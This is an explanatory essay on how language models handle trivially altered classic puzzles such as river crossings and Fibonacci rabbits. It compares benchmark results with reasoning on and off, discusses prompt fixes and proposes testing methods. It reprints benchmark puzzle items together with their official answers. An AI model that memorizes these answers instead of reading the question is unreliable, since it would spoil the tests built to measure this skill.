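In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 questions based on ten well-known puzzles with the difficulty taken out. In one, an attendant has to make room for another car in a partly full parking garage with infinitely many spaces. (In the famous version, an infinite hotel is completely full and every guest has to move.) In another, a gardener who needs exactly 3 gallons of water has a 3-gallon jug. Where an edit left several possible answers, the team added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution".

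The study prints no river-crossing puzzles, but one of its acknowledged sources, the AI software company Vellum, published one as an example of a puzzle that drew illogical answers. In it, a farmer has a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a boat with "three secure separate compartments". If each compartment holds one item, the farmer needs only one crossing. Even if PuzzleTrivial includes this question, the study reports only total scores, not how models did on it.

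Each model answered every question 16 times, and another language model graded the answers. The scores below are pass@1, the share of attempts that were correct. The last two columns show how often the model noticed the changed condition, by a measure explained below.

| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Noticed without reasoning | Noticed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
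| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3, then R1 | 54.0% | 50.5% | 80.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, then QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 73.0% | 97.7% |

The first four rows each compare one model with its reasoning off and on, which is the cleanest test. In the last two rows, the reasoning model is a separate product trained from the other one. (The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

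Claude and the two Qwen3 models scored 20 to 31 points lower when they reasoned. Gemini's score hardly changed, and the gap between the DeepSeek models is within the margin of error. QwQ-32B is the exception, scoring about 8 points higher than the model it was built on.

These numbers come from only ten types of puzzle, so the sample is smaller than it looks. If each type has eight questions, a model that fails all the questions of one type loses 10 points, so Claude's drop could come from just two types. Sixteen attempts at each question reliably measure how a model does on these ten types, but not how it would do on others.

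### Noticing without using

Jang and colleagues wanted to distinguish cases where a model overlooks the changed condition from cases where it notices the condition but follows the familiar solution anyway. They call the second kind of failure reasoning rigidity.

To tell them apart, they gave GPT-4o mini the first 15 paragraphs of each reply, along with the question and the correct solution. If any part of the reply resembled a step of the correct solution, they counted the model as having perceived the condition in that attempt. They then measured the model's accuracy on those attempts alone.

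With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B noticed the condition in 96.3 percent of its attempts and got 38.3 percent of those right. The share of all attempts in which it noticed and still failed is therefore

0.963 × (1 − 0.383) ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent. With reasoning off, the same calculation gives 22 percent. For Claude the figure rises from 18 to 27 percent.

The calculation also explains why QwQ-32B did better than its base model. QwQ-32B noticed the condition far more often, but in the attempts where each model noticed it, QwQ-32B was right 39 percent of the time and the base model 41 percent. Its whole improvement came from noticing the condition more often.

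The measure favors reasoning models, though, because a long reply that considers many ideas is more likely than a short one to mention the right idea, even if the model never takes it seriously. The measure is probably also unreliable for OpenAI's models. It found that o4-mini noticed the condition only 40 percent of the time, but OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning, so GPT-4o mini may have had little to look at besides the final answer. Claude noticed the condition less often with reasoning than without, so rigidity doesn't account for all of its extra errors.

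One of the clearest failures involves an edited version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle. In the original, a pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month, the young also breed, and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). The edited version says that the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there will never be any more rabbits. A model without reasoning got this right, but a reasoning model considered the literal meaning, dismissed it as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and used the Fibonacci sequence.

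Jang and colleagues sort such failures into three patterns:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model thinks up several readings of a plain condition, sometimes drifts between them, and doesn't settle on the obvious one.
- **Input distrust:** the model decides that the condition is a typing error or a bad translation. One question stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model took that statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
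- **Partial instruction attention:** the model uses only some of the instructions, usually the last or the most conspicuous ones.

With the 300 kg boat, for example, input distrust would mean deciding that the user had meant 100.

To track how the old solution gets into the reasoning, the team also compared each paragraph with the solutions to the original and edited questions, and calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy changed little until that share reached about 40 percent, then fell sharply. In replies that ended up wrong, the share grew as the reasoning went on, so the models tended to start with the edited question and drift toward the familiar original. Models without long reasoning showed no consistent drift.

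### Twenty-five puzzles and the opposite result

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) edited 25 classic puzzles by hand into 149 variants with different answers. Three people marked the replies of six commercial models, which the study groups into three pairs labeled "Thinking" and "Non-Thinking".

| Thinking model | Other model | Correct | Only the thinking model correct | Only the other model correct |
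|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4o | 59.7% and 29.5% | 48 puzzles | 3 puzzles |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% and 48.3% | 33 puzzles | 18 puzzles |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.4% and 46.3% | 37 puzzles | 25 puzzles |

All three thinking models came out ahead. o3 clearly did better than GPT-4o, which solved only three puzzles that o3 missed. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the DeepMind-led study of unpuzzles, also found o3 far ahead of GPT-4o. The other two gains are less certain. If two equally good models disagreed on 62 puzzles, they would split them at least as unevenly as 37 to 25 about one time in six. For the Gemini split, the chance is about one in twenty.

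But each row compares two different models. Claude Sonnet 4 is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the stronger model in its family. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason, as Jang and colleagues' table shows, so "Non-Thinking" describes it only if the team turned reasoning off. Newer or stronger models did better on altered puzzles, but these results can't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

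None of the printed examples has a boat, but one involves a river. On a hot, rainy day, a man calls his dog from the far bank, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald, whereas in the usual riddle the river is frozen.

The study's ant puzzle is a better match for what Jang and colleagues describe. In the original puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never meet and the chance is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One identified the change but discarded it, writing that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

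### Why the studies disagree

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, which makes their study a useful comparison. Their collection, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of written problems in Chinese, most of them at elementary-school level, and 57 pairs with pictures. Each pair consists of an original problem and a version with a small but crucial change. In one original, two cars set out toward each other from cities 300 km apart, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

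On RoR-Bench's altered problems, Claude scored 26.8 percent without reasoning and 25.1 percent with it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21.4 percent without reasoning and 23.8 percent with it. Reasoning lowered Claude's score by 20 points on PuzzleTrivial but by less than 2 points on RoR-Bench, so the effect of reasoning depends heavily on the choice of questions.

Some altered puzzles still require work. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to preserve the reasoning in each puzzle while changing its answer, although they also describe making the questions as trivial as possible. Reasoning clearly helps when a variant needs a new calculation. PuzzleTrivial leaves nothing to calculate, so a long chain of reasoning adds little and has many chances to go wrong. One-trip river crossings are more like PuzzleTrivial.

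Ambiguous questions may also penalize reasoning. In one PuzzleTrivial item, the solver knows which scroll in a row holds the secret of immortality and must find it in as few inspections as possible. The official answer is one, but a careful solver could argue for zero, since they already know where the scroll is. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, a condemned man has to choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days. Models picked the lions and claimed that they would be dead or too weak to attack. That fits the usual riddle, where the lions have starved for years, but lions can easily go three days without food. The official answer is the first room because the fires are in a fireplace, but that isn't obvious either.

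The other half of Jang and colleagues' collection consists of 84 altered competition problems in mathematics, and some of these have wrong official answers. GPT-4o mini proposed the changes, o4-mini filtered them, and a person with mathematical training checked the result. One of the six problems printed as samples asks for all real solutions of

(x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2

given that *x* is not 1. The official solutions are 3 and −1, but *x* = −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/(*ghi*), where the letters are the numbers from 1 to 9 and *a* to *f* are consecutive. The official solution is 1/36. A smaller value is

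(2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84

The team marked these problems by exact match, so a model that correctly ruled out −1 would lose the point, and one that forgot to check would get it. Such marking errors can't explain the PuzzleTrivial scores, which come from different questions.

Marking is another possible cause. A language model marked the PuzzleTrivial answers, and the study reports no human check of those marks. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used human markers for their six commercial models, and found that their automatic marker agreed with the humans about 96 percent of the time. Yan and colleagues had to instruct their marker, GPT-4o, not to question the official answer. Without that instruction, it objected to the altered problems instead of marking the replies, much as the DeepMind-led team's markers had rejected correct reasoning. A marker that does this would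 lower every model's scores, but perhaps not equally, since a long reply contains more to object to.

Finally, the amount of reasoning affects scores, though not always in the same direction. OpenAI lets users set o4-mini's effort to low, medium or high. On altered problems from MATH500, a standard collection, it scored 26.5 percent at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 38.5 at high. On those from the AIME, an American school competition, it scored 19.1, 25.0 and 22.8 percent at the same settings. The scores in the study's main comparison match the low setting, so o4-mini's poor 29.5 percent on PuzzleTrivial may also be due to low effort. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, did better on the altered problems when the team cut its reasoning short.

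*PHANTOM RECALL* reports a related finding about smaller open models. Qwen wrote 51 steps on average when it was wrong, while Llama wrote 5. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes errors. Qwen was also the most accurate of the five models, and a puzzle that confuses a model can make it both write more and fail.

### How many rooms are there?

A better way to test the effect of reasoning length is to control it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models different reasoning budgets for the same questions. They also ran a version that left the length of reasoning up to the models.

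One part of the study used 812 trivial counting questions written to look like famous paradoxes. A question might say that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7 percent chance that at least two share a birthday, and then ask how many rooms there are. The answer is one. The models often began by noting that the problem resembled the birthday paradox, then tried to apply the mathematics of that paradox. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets.

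Gema and colleagues also added irrelevant mathematical statements to some of the questions. When they set the budgets, accuracy tended to go up with these additions, most of all for o3. Their explanation is that the added statements hid the paradox, so o3 no longer recognized it and simply answered the question. This fits the results for the retold unpuzzles, which models solved more often when the wording was unfamiliar. A short question about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage has no such clutter, so the puzzle should be very easy to recognize.

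Long reasoning can also cause errors when there is no famous puzzle to recall. In a plainer version, the prompt gives you an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with longer reasoning. It appears to have tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. So longer reasoning isn't harmful in general, but it can be when a trivial question comes with details that make it look harder.

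### Instructions, examples and time limits

If models fail because they add things the question doesn't mention, the simplest remedy is to tell them not to. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a strict prompt that tells the model to read the problem twice, solve it step by step and check the answer against the original question. The prompt bans memorized solutions, unstated assumptions and "standard" interpretations, and tells the model to point out missing information rather than guess.

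All five open models improved on the 149 variants:

| Model | Usual prompt | Strict prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% | 10.1 |
| Qwen | 49.7% | 56.4% | 6.7 |
| Phi | 32.2% | 38.3% | 6.1 |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% | 5.4 |
| Llama | 30.9% | 35.6% | 4.7 |

The gains range from seven to fifteen puzzles. For commercial models, the study reports a gain of roughly 10 percent but doesn't list them separately. The team refined the prompt by trying it on benchmark problems and adding a rule for each kind of failure. They describe no puzzles held back for a final test, so the gains may be smaller on new questions. The study also gives no scores for the strict prompt on the original puzzles, so any loss of accuracy on them is unknown.

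Jang and colleagues did measure the drawback, but only for Qwen3-32B on mathematics problems. They tried three hints, which assured the model that the problem contained no typos and told it to follow the instructions as written. They also tried stopping the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and making the model answer immediately. These are the results for the AIME problems.

| What the team changed | Altered problems correct | Original problems correct |
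|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6% | 72.8% |
| Added the most effective hint | 42.6% | 75.7% |
| Stopped reasoning after 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| Stopped reasoning after 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Stopped reasoning after 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |

The time limits lower scores more than they raise them. The shortest one adds 22 points on the altered problems but removes 44 on the originals, which do need long reasoning. The effects were smaller on the MATH500 problems, with a gain of 11 points and a loss of 17 or 18.

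The hints seem to have worked better than Jang and colleagues conclude. The most effective one added 13 points on the altered AIME problems and 10 on the altered MATH500 problems, with no measurable loss on the originals. Jang and colleagues write that some hints harmed performance on the originals, but the largest drop was 3 points, well within the margin of error. They also write that the model remained rigid, and Qwen3-32B did still fail more than half of the altered problems. The study did not test the hints on PuzzleTrivial, where one might expect them to matter most.

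Yan and colleagues tested a similar assurance on far more models. They told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and added, "please strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem". This raised scores on the altered problems by 5 points on average. OpenAI's o1 gained 11, going from 29.9 to 41.0 percent, and lost nothing on the originals. Gemini 2.0 Pro also gained 11, but its score on the originals fell from 81.9 to 44.4 because it read them too literally. When a problem described a coin game and asked whether it was fair, Gemini replied that the problem neither defined fairness nor asked whether the game was fair.

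Examples helped about as much. For nine of the leading models, showing the original problem and its solution first added 5 points on average, and including the assurance as well raised the gain to 12.5. Showing five other altered problems with their solutions added about 10. The best result was o1's 49.4 percent, far below the 86 percent it scored on the originals. Across all the models tested, including weaker ones, the average gains were only 3, 8 and 6 points, in the same order. Yan and colleagues give no scores for original problems after such examples, and a model that has just seen five altered problems might well mistake an original for another altered one.

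One of their examples is a river crossing that is nearly a one-trip variant. Four people who take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim a river have one swimming ring, which two can share. In the original, someone has to keep bringing the ring back, and the group needs 17 minutes, as in the puzzle about four men and a boat. In the altered version, only the slowest person can't swim without the ring, so the others can swim alongside and everyone is across in 10 minutes with no return trip.

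Yan and colleagues gave o1 an English translation of this puzzle, with the original puzzle and its solution as an example. The model still had the swimmers bring the ring back, which Yan and colleagues count as a failure. It certainly missed the point, but the question asks how everyone can cross within 17 minutes. The old plan takes exactly 17, so it is a valid answer even though the return trips are unnecessary.

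### When a correction is helpful

The models may be right to treat a changed puzzle as a possible mistake. A user who asks about a man and a goat may have forgotten the wolf, and one who sends a famous puzzle with one odd detail may have mistyped it. Jang and colleagues accept that attributing an odd condition to user error is "not inherently incorrect".

The swimming-ring puzzle supports this defence, though probably not by design. As translated, the original never says that anyone needs the ring, and it gives the time each person takes to swim across alone. On a literal reading, all four could swim across together in 10 minutes, with or without a ring. The expected answer of 17 minutes requires the reader to assume an unstated rule. Ordinary questions often rely on such assumptions, and the collapse of Gemini 2.0 Pro's score shows what can happen when a model stops making them.

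The assurance that there were no mistakes tested this defence. If models had failed only because they were correcting supposed errors, it should have removed most of the gap between the original and altered problems. The gap averaged 52 points, and the assurance reduced it by 5, or about a tenth. For o1, it reduced the gap by a fifth. These figures probably understate the role of correction, because a model that disregards a condition in the question may also disregard an assurance about it. Still, correction is unlikely to explain all of the remaining nine tenths.

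How good an excuse a typo is also depends on the edit. A capacity of 300 kg differs from 100 kg by one digit, so a typing error is quite plausible. But nobody accidentally writes "permanently infertile", says that a problem is not the Tower of Hanoi, or gives a boat three secure compartments.

Another of Yan and colleagues' problems falls in between. A boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water spends 8 hours "drifting" downstream on a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long it takes to return. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the water, so it has gone 24 km, and the return at 12 km/h takes 2 hours. o1 assumed that the engine had been running, as in the usual textbook problem, and answered 12 hours. It made the same mistake when the word was "floating", but got it right when the question used both words, which are harder to dismiss as a careless choice than either word alone.

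A model should tell the user when it corrects a question, even if the correction is sensible. In the reply about the ants, the model stated which question it was answering, so a reader could object. If a model concludes in its hidden reasoning that 300 must mean 100, and then replies "nine crossings", the user doesn't get that chance. The model would do better to answer both versions, as GPT-4o did for the man and the goat.

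## How the models of 2026 do, and what developers changed

As of early December 2026 there appears to be no published test of one-trip variants on the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Kimi K3. Failures by older models are poor evidence about these, because newer models have generally done better on altered puzzles. The available evidence from 2026 comes from slightly earlier models, and most of it concerns related puzzles. (The latest scores on cpldcpu's collection are also totals for a mixed set of prompts.)

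### A cabbage, a goat and no wolf

The closest thing to a one-trip test is a single question to Kimi, a Chinese model. The GitHub user sixhobbits posted the conversation, including the model's reasoning, as *kimi cabbage* on 20 April 2026. The first question is how to get a cabbage and a goat across the river, with no mention of a boat, its capacity or any danger.

Kimi first described the classic puzzle, including its rules and the need for several trips. It then wrote that the user "only mentions a cabbage and a goat (not a wolf)". ChatGPT had done worse on nearly the same question in International Policy Digest, where it added the wolf from the classic puzzle.

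But Kimi kept the old limit of one item per crossing. For a while it treated the task as impossible, because the goat would eat the cabbage once both were on the far bank. It failed to account for their owner, who would be there too. One workaround it listed was to carry both at once if they were small, which is the one-trip answer, but it didn't pursue this. It eventually corrected its mistake about the far bank and answered that the user should take the goat over, come back alone and then take the cabbage.

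Those three crossings are correct if the boat holds only one item besides the rower, but one crossing is enough if everything fits. Kimi's final answer doesn't mention that it assumed a small boat, so a user with a larger one would make two unnecessary crossings. A better answer would have said that both items can go at once if they fit, and given the three crossings as the alternative.

This is a much milder error than reciting the classic plan. Kimi left out the wolf and four of the seven crossings, but still assumed the boat couldn't carry everything at once. The record has only one attempt, and the question didn't state the boat's capacity, so it doesn't show what Kimi would do if told that everything fits.

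### A cabbage that eats goats

The second question in the record is harder. It includes the wolf again, and the user can take one item at a time. Unlike in the classic puzzle, the wolf will eat the cabbage and the cabbage will eat the goat if they are left alone together.

The cabbage is now in both forbidden pairs, which was the goat's position in the original. The wolf and the goat can safely wait together. Swapping "goat" and "cabbage" in the classic plan therefore gives a correct answer:

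1. Take the cabbage over.
2. Come back alone.
3. Take the wolf over.
4. Bring the cabbage back.
5. Take the goat over.
6. Come back alone.
7. Take the cabbage over.

No shorter plan works, for the same reason as in the original puzzle. This question therefore tests whether a model can adapt a long plan, and answering "just take them all at once" would be wrong.

Kimi answered, "It's impossible," though its reasoning came close to the solution several times. The reasoning established that the cabbage had to go first, and it considered taking the wolf over and bringing the cabbage back. That would leave the wolf on the far bank and everything else on the near one, which is the position after the fourth crossing. The reasoning rejected this because the goat and the cabbage would be left together when the user departed. It missed that the user could take the goat along and leave the cabbage by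 itself.

Its explanation also contradicts itself. Kimi wrote that the puzzle works only when the middle item is the one that can't be left with either of the others, and the cabbage is that item here. Kimi had written out the classic plan while answering the first question, but didn't apply it to this one, where it would have helped. In the one-trip failures, by contrast, models used the plan when they didn't need it. Kimi called this a "trick question" in its reasoning, so it may have been too quick to treat the changed puzzle as broken.

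The model was probably Kimi 2.6, since TechStackups' *Kimi 2.6 vs Opus 4.7 and Cabbages* discusses the same kind of swap. Its writer, a software engineer, finds that most newer models can tell when someone is trying to trick them but can't necessarily solve the changed puzzle. Kimi's two replies fit that finding, though one attempt at each question is very weak evidence.

Fair Observer's older essay *Where Is the AGI in LLMs if They Cannot Cross the River?* (2025) tested only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither of its altered puzzles is a one-trip variant. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake on one of them, repeatedly proposing plans for a puzzle that has no solution. That puzzle adds a bucket of meat, and something gets eaten whatever the man takes first.

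The essay's other puzzle also includes the meat, but the hay and the meat protect each other when they are together. GPT-4o used the same nine steps in 12 of 13 sessions and broke a rule in ten of those 12. Its steps appear to be single crossings, so the plan would have nine crossings where seven are enough. The two extra crossings come from bringing an animal back, as in the classic plan. The difference looks larger in the essay, which compares the nine steps with its own four-step solution but counts a trip there and back as one step.

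### With and without reasoning

*GIM*'s puzzle about a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a dove gives somewhat better evidence about the models of early 2026. A person who weighs 60 kg has a raft that can carry 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, and the cabbage and the dove 1 kg each, but holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift. All of them together come to 82 − 5 = 77 kg, so one crossing is impossible. The wolf, the cabbage and the dove can share the raft, though:

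60 + 10 + 1 + 1 − 5 = 67 kg

The person can therefore take the goat over, come back, and take the rest, which makes three crossings. The classic seven-crossing plan would still be legal if the dove travelled with the cabbage, but the goal is to use the fewest crossings.

The *GIM* team gave this puzzle to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, five times each, at the highest reasoning setting available. The average score was 0.796 out of 1, which isn't the share of right answers. Two of the four marks are for ruling out one crossing and two crossings, so a reply could give the right number and a right plan and still lose half the marks. A reply that got both wrong should get half marks at most, so the average couldn't have reached 0.796 if more than about 41 percent of the replies had done that. Most replies therefore probably got at least the number or the plan right,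 and possibly all of them did. That is a fairly good result, because the team designed its problems to defeat at least two of three leading models.

Results with reasoning off look worse, but they come from different puzzles. In the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, nine models without reasoning answered only about half of the altered riddles correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered them literally, while each of the other eight answered as if there were a trick more than a third of the time. The team also tried to run one model, Qwen3.5, with reasoning on, but the requests kept timing out.

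*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared famous probability puzzles with disguised versions. The models without active reasoning, including GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and two Mistral models, did worst. One of the altered questions was based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing one. Switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. In the altered version the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended it. This resembles the error on one-trip river crossings, where models also give an answer that is right for the original puzzle but wrong for the altered one.

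These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models that reasoned may also have been stronger in other ways. *GIM* has a cleaner comparison because it tested the same model, Google's open Gemma 4 31B, with and without reasoning. With a medium amount of reasoning, the model scored about one unit higher than with none, on an ability scale where the whole leaderboard spans roughly three. But the test covered 820 varied problems, and probably few of them were trivial questions that look like famous puzzles. On puzzles of that kind, reasoning had made Claude 3.7 Sonnet worse in 2025. Nobody seems to have published the more direct test of asking a current model the same one-trip question many times with reasoning on and off.

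### Anthropic's instruction to quote the puzzle

For about seven months, Claude's system prompt included an instruction to watch for altered puzzles. A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation in its chatbot. The dated versions on Anthropic's *System Prompts* page show when the company added and removed the instruction.

| Date of the prompt | Model | What it told Claude to do |
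|---|---|---|
| 12 July and 9 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Think through logic problems step by step; nothing on familiar puzzles |
| 22 October and 22 November 2024 | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | For a familiar puzzle, write out the stated constraints and quote the user's message for each |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | For a classic puzzle, first quote every constraint or premise word for word |
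| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing on familiar puzzles |

The October version also included the reason: "Sometimes Claude can accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles". So Anthropic knew about the problem a few months after the river-crossing screenshots spread, although the prompt doesn't mention river crossings. The prompt already included an instruction to think step by step, but Anthropic evidently didn't consider that enough.

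Quoting could make the boat's capacity harder to overlook. With Gowers's question about the chickens, Claude would have to copy out that the boat has room for "one person and two animals" just before answering. Quoting could also keep Claude from making up a rule about something getting eaten, because it would find no such rule to quote. Many of the models that got the puzzle about the man and the sheep wrong had made up a rule like that.

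But quoting a condition does little if the model then ignores it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had repeated the 300 kg limit in its reply about the four people and still concluded that they couldn't all cross at once. The instruction also works only if Claude recognizes the puzzle as a familiar one.

O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes the instruction as one of several "hotfixes" for well-known trick questions. Another told Claude to number the letters when someone asks how many a word has. Such fixes are quick because they require no new training. The drawback is that they appear in every conversation, including those unrelated to puzzles.

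Anthropic didn't say in the prompts why it dropped the instruction. In *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, Breunig (2025) found the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 prompts nearly identical, so Anthropic probably removed the instruction deliberately. Perhaps the newer models needed the reminder less, or the reminder made too many ordinary answers long-winded. The later prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 don't include it either. The habit hadn't disappeared by 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 got only about 30 percent of Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles right.

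It is hard to tell how much the instruction helped. These system prompts apply to Claude's website and apps but not to the API, the service through which other programs use the model. Researchers who use the API therefore test Claude without the instruction unless they add it themselves. One could easily measure its effect by giving the same version of Claude the same puzzles with and without that sentence. The closest evidence is that the prompts telling other models to read a problem literally brought modest gains.

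This fix is easy to trace because Anthropic publishes its prompts. A company that edited an unpublished prompt, or added altered puzzles to its training data, would leave much less evidence.

### When the new answer is the memorized one

The question about the man and the goat is now a poor test because people have shared it so widely. As with cpldcpu's public prompts, a model may have learned the new answer from the web, or a developer could have added the question to the training data on purpose, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model has become better at reading altered puzzles.

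Training on altered puzzles may be a legitimate fix, because a model that sees enough different ones might learn to check what a question states. Fascendini and colleagues suggest training on questions like theirs, but they leave open whether this would reduce the error and whether any improvement would carry over to questions that aren't riddles. The important result is therefore how the model does on variants it hasn't seen.

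Rewording the puzzle is the simplest check, but it has limits. In the study of probability puzzles, some of the stronger models identified the famous original despite the new wording. Replacing the wolf, goat and cabbage with a fox, hen and corn changes very little, because that version is also on the web.

Changing the numbers at random is harder to prepare for. Suppose a farmer has five sheep that get along with one another. By the formula for harmless cargo, the fewest crossings depend on the boat as follows:

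| Sheep that fit in the boat with the farmer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest crossings | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A model that has learned to answer "one" to every simple-looking river puzzle would get only the last of these right, and a model that always answers "seven" would get none right.

Puzzles with a safety rule have no such simple formula, but a computer can work out the answers. Utsho and colleagues define each river crossing by the number of actor–agent pairs and the number of seats in the boat. With *n* pairs, each of the 2*n* people can be on either bank, and so can the boat, which gives 2 to the power of 2*n* + 1 arrangements. Three pairs give only 128, which a program can check almost instantly. A tester can choose the numbers of pairs and seats at random and include some boats that hold everyone.

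Another approach is to vary the starting position, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) does in its training data so that models learn the rules of the crossing instead of one fixed sequence. Some of the pairs may already be across when the puzzle starts. If only one pair is left on the near bank with a boat for two, the answer is a single crossing, even though the puzzle looks like the usual long one.

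The most informative test is to give a model the original and altered puzzles in separate conversations and count a success only if it gets both right, so it can't pass with only the classic plan or only a memorized trick answer. The riddle study and *PHANTOM RECALL*, by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, both include originals and variants but score them separately.

Keeping some questions secret also helps. The *GIM* team kept all 820 of its problems private until it had tested the models, so no model could have learned the answer to the dove puzzle from them. The team has since published 615 problems and held back 205. If a later model does much better on the public problems than on the private ones, it has probably trained on them. The dove puzzle is now public, so a future model's success on it will mean less than the scores from 2026.

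All of these tests need repeated attempts. If a model answers a question correctly 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because a model that fails that often has about a 5 percent chance of getting 20 right in a row:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 100 correct answers out of 100, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3 percent.

### Having the model write a program

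A model can write a program to search for the shortest plan instead of planning the crossings itself. The search doesn't rely on a memorized copy of Alcuin's solution. The usual method is breadth-first search, which *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* sets out in 17 lines. The program starts with the opening position and lists every safe position that one crossing can reach. If the goal isn't among them, it lists those that take two crossings, then three, and so on, skipping positions it has already listed. The first plan that reaches the goal is therefore a shortest one. If the program runs out of new positions, the puzzle has no solution.

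The search would end after the first round on a one-trip variant. It would also have corrected Kimi's answer of "It's impossible" to the puzzle with the hungry cabbage, since that puzzle has only ten safe states, like the original.

But someone has to translate the puzzle into code, and a model that does this can fall back on the classic version. If the boat in the question holds all three items but the model writes a capacity of one, the search will correctly find seven crossings for the wrong puzzle. A person can still spot this mistake much more easily in a program, where the capacity is a single number to fix, than in several pages of reasoning.

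Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, tested models on McCarthy's variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. They report that models almost always failed to write a working search program, except for standard problems whose programs the models may have memorized. Small variations on those standard problems still caused trouble.

| Method, with models from 2024 | McCarthy's variants solved |
|---|---|
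| Claude 3 Opus, answering directly | 0 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.0, answering directly | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4, answering directly | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4, writing and revising Python programs | 5 |
| o1-preview, answering directly | 7 |
| o1-preview with Ishay and Lee's method | 7 |

Their method has the model describe the puzzle in a formal language for actions and their effects. For instance, one rule states that crossing changes the boat's location. A separate program then searches for a solution. The model also writes small checks, such as whether an overloaded boat can cross, and revises its rules if the results look wrong. On 30 problems, including variations on other puzzles, these revisions raised the number of correct results from 5 to 15.

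On McCarthy's variants, the method solved no more problems automatically than o1-preview did alone. Its benefit was that people could repair the failures, with about three corrections per problem on average. The models that answered directly generally still failed after people pointed out their mistakes.

Ishay and Lee ran these tests in May and September 2024, and the models of 2026 are much better at programming, so the failure rates are out of date. Errors in translating the puzzle into a program depend less on the generation of the model, because the program will find the single crossing only if the model takes the boat's capacity from the question rather than from memory.
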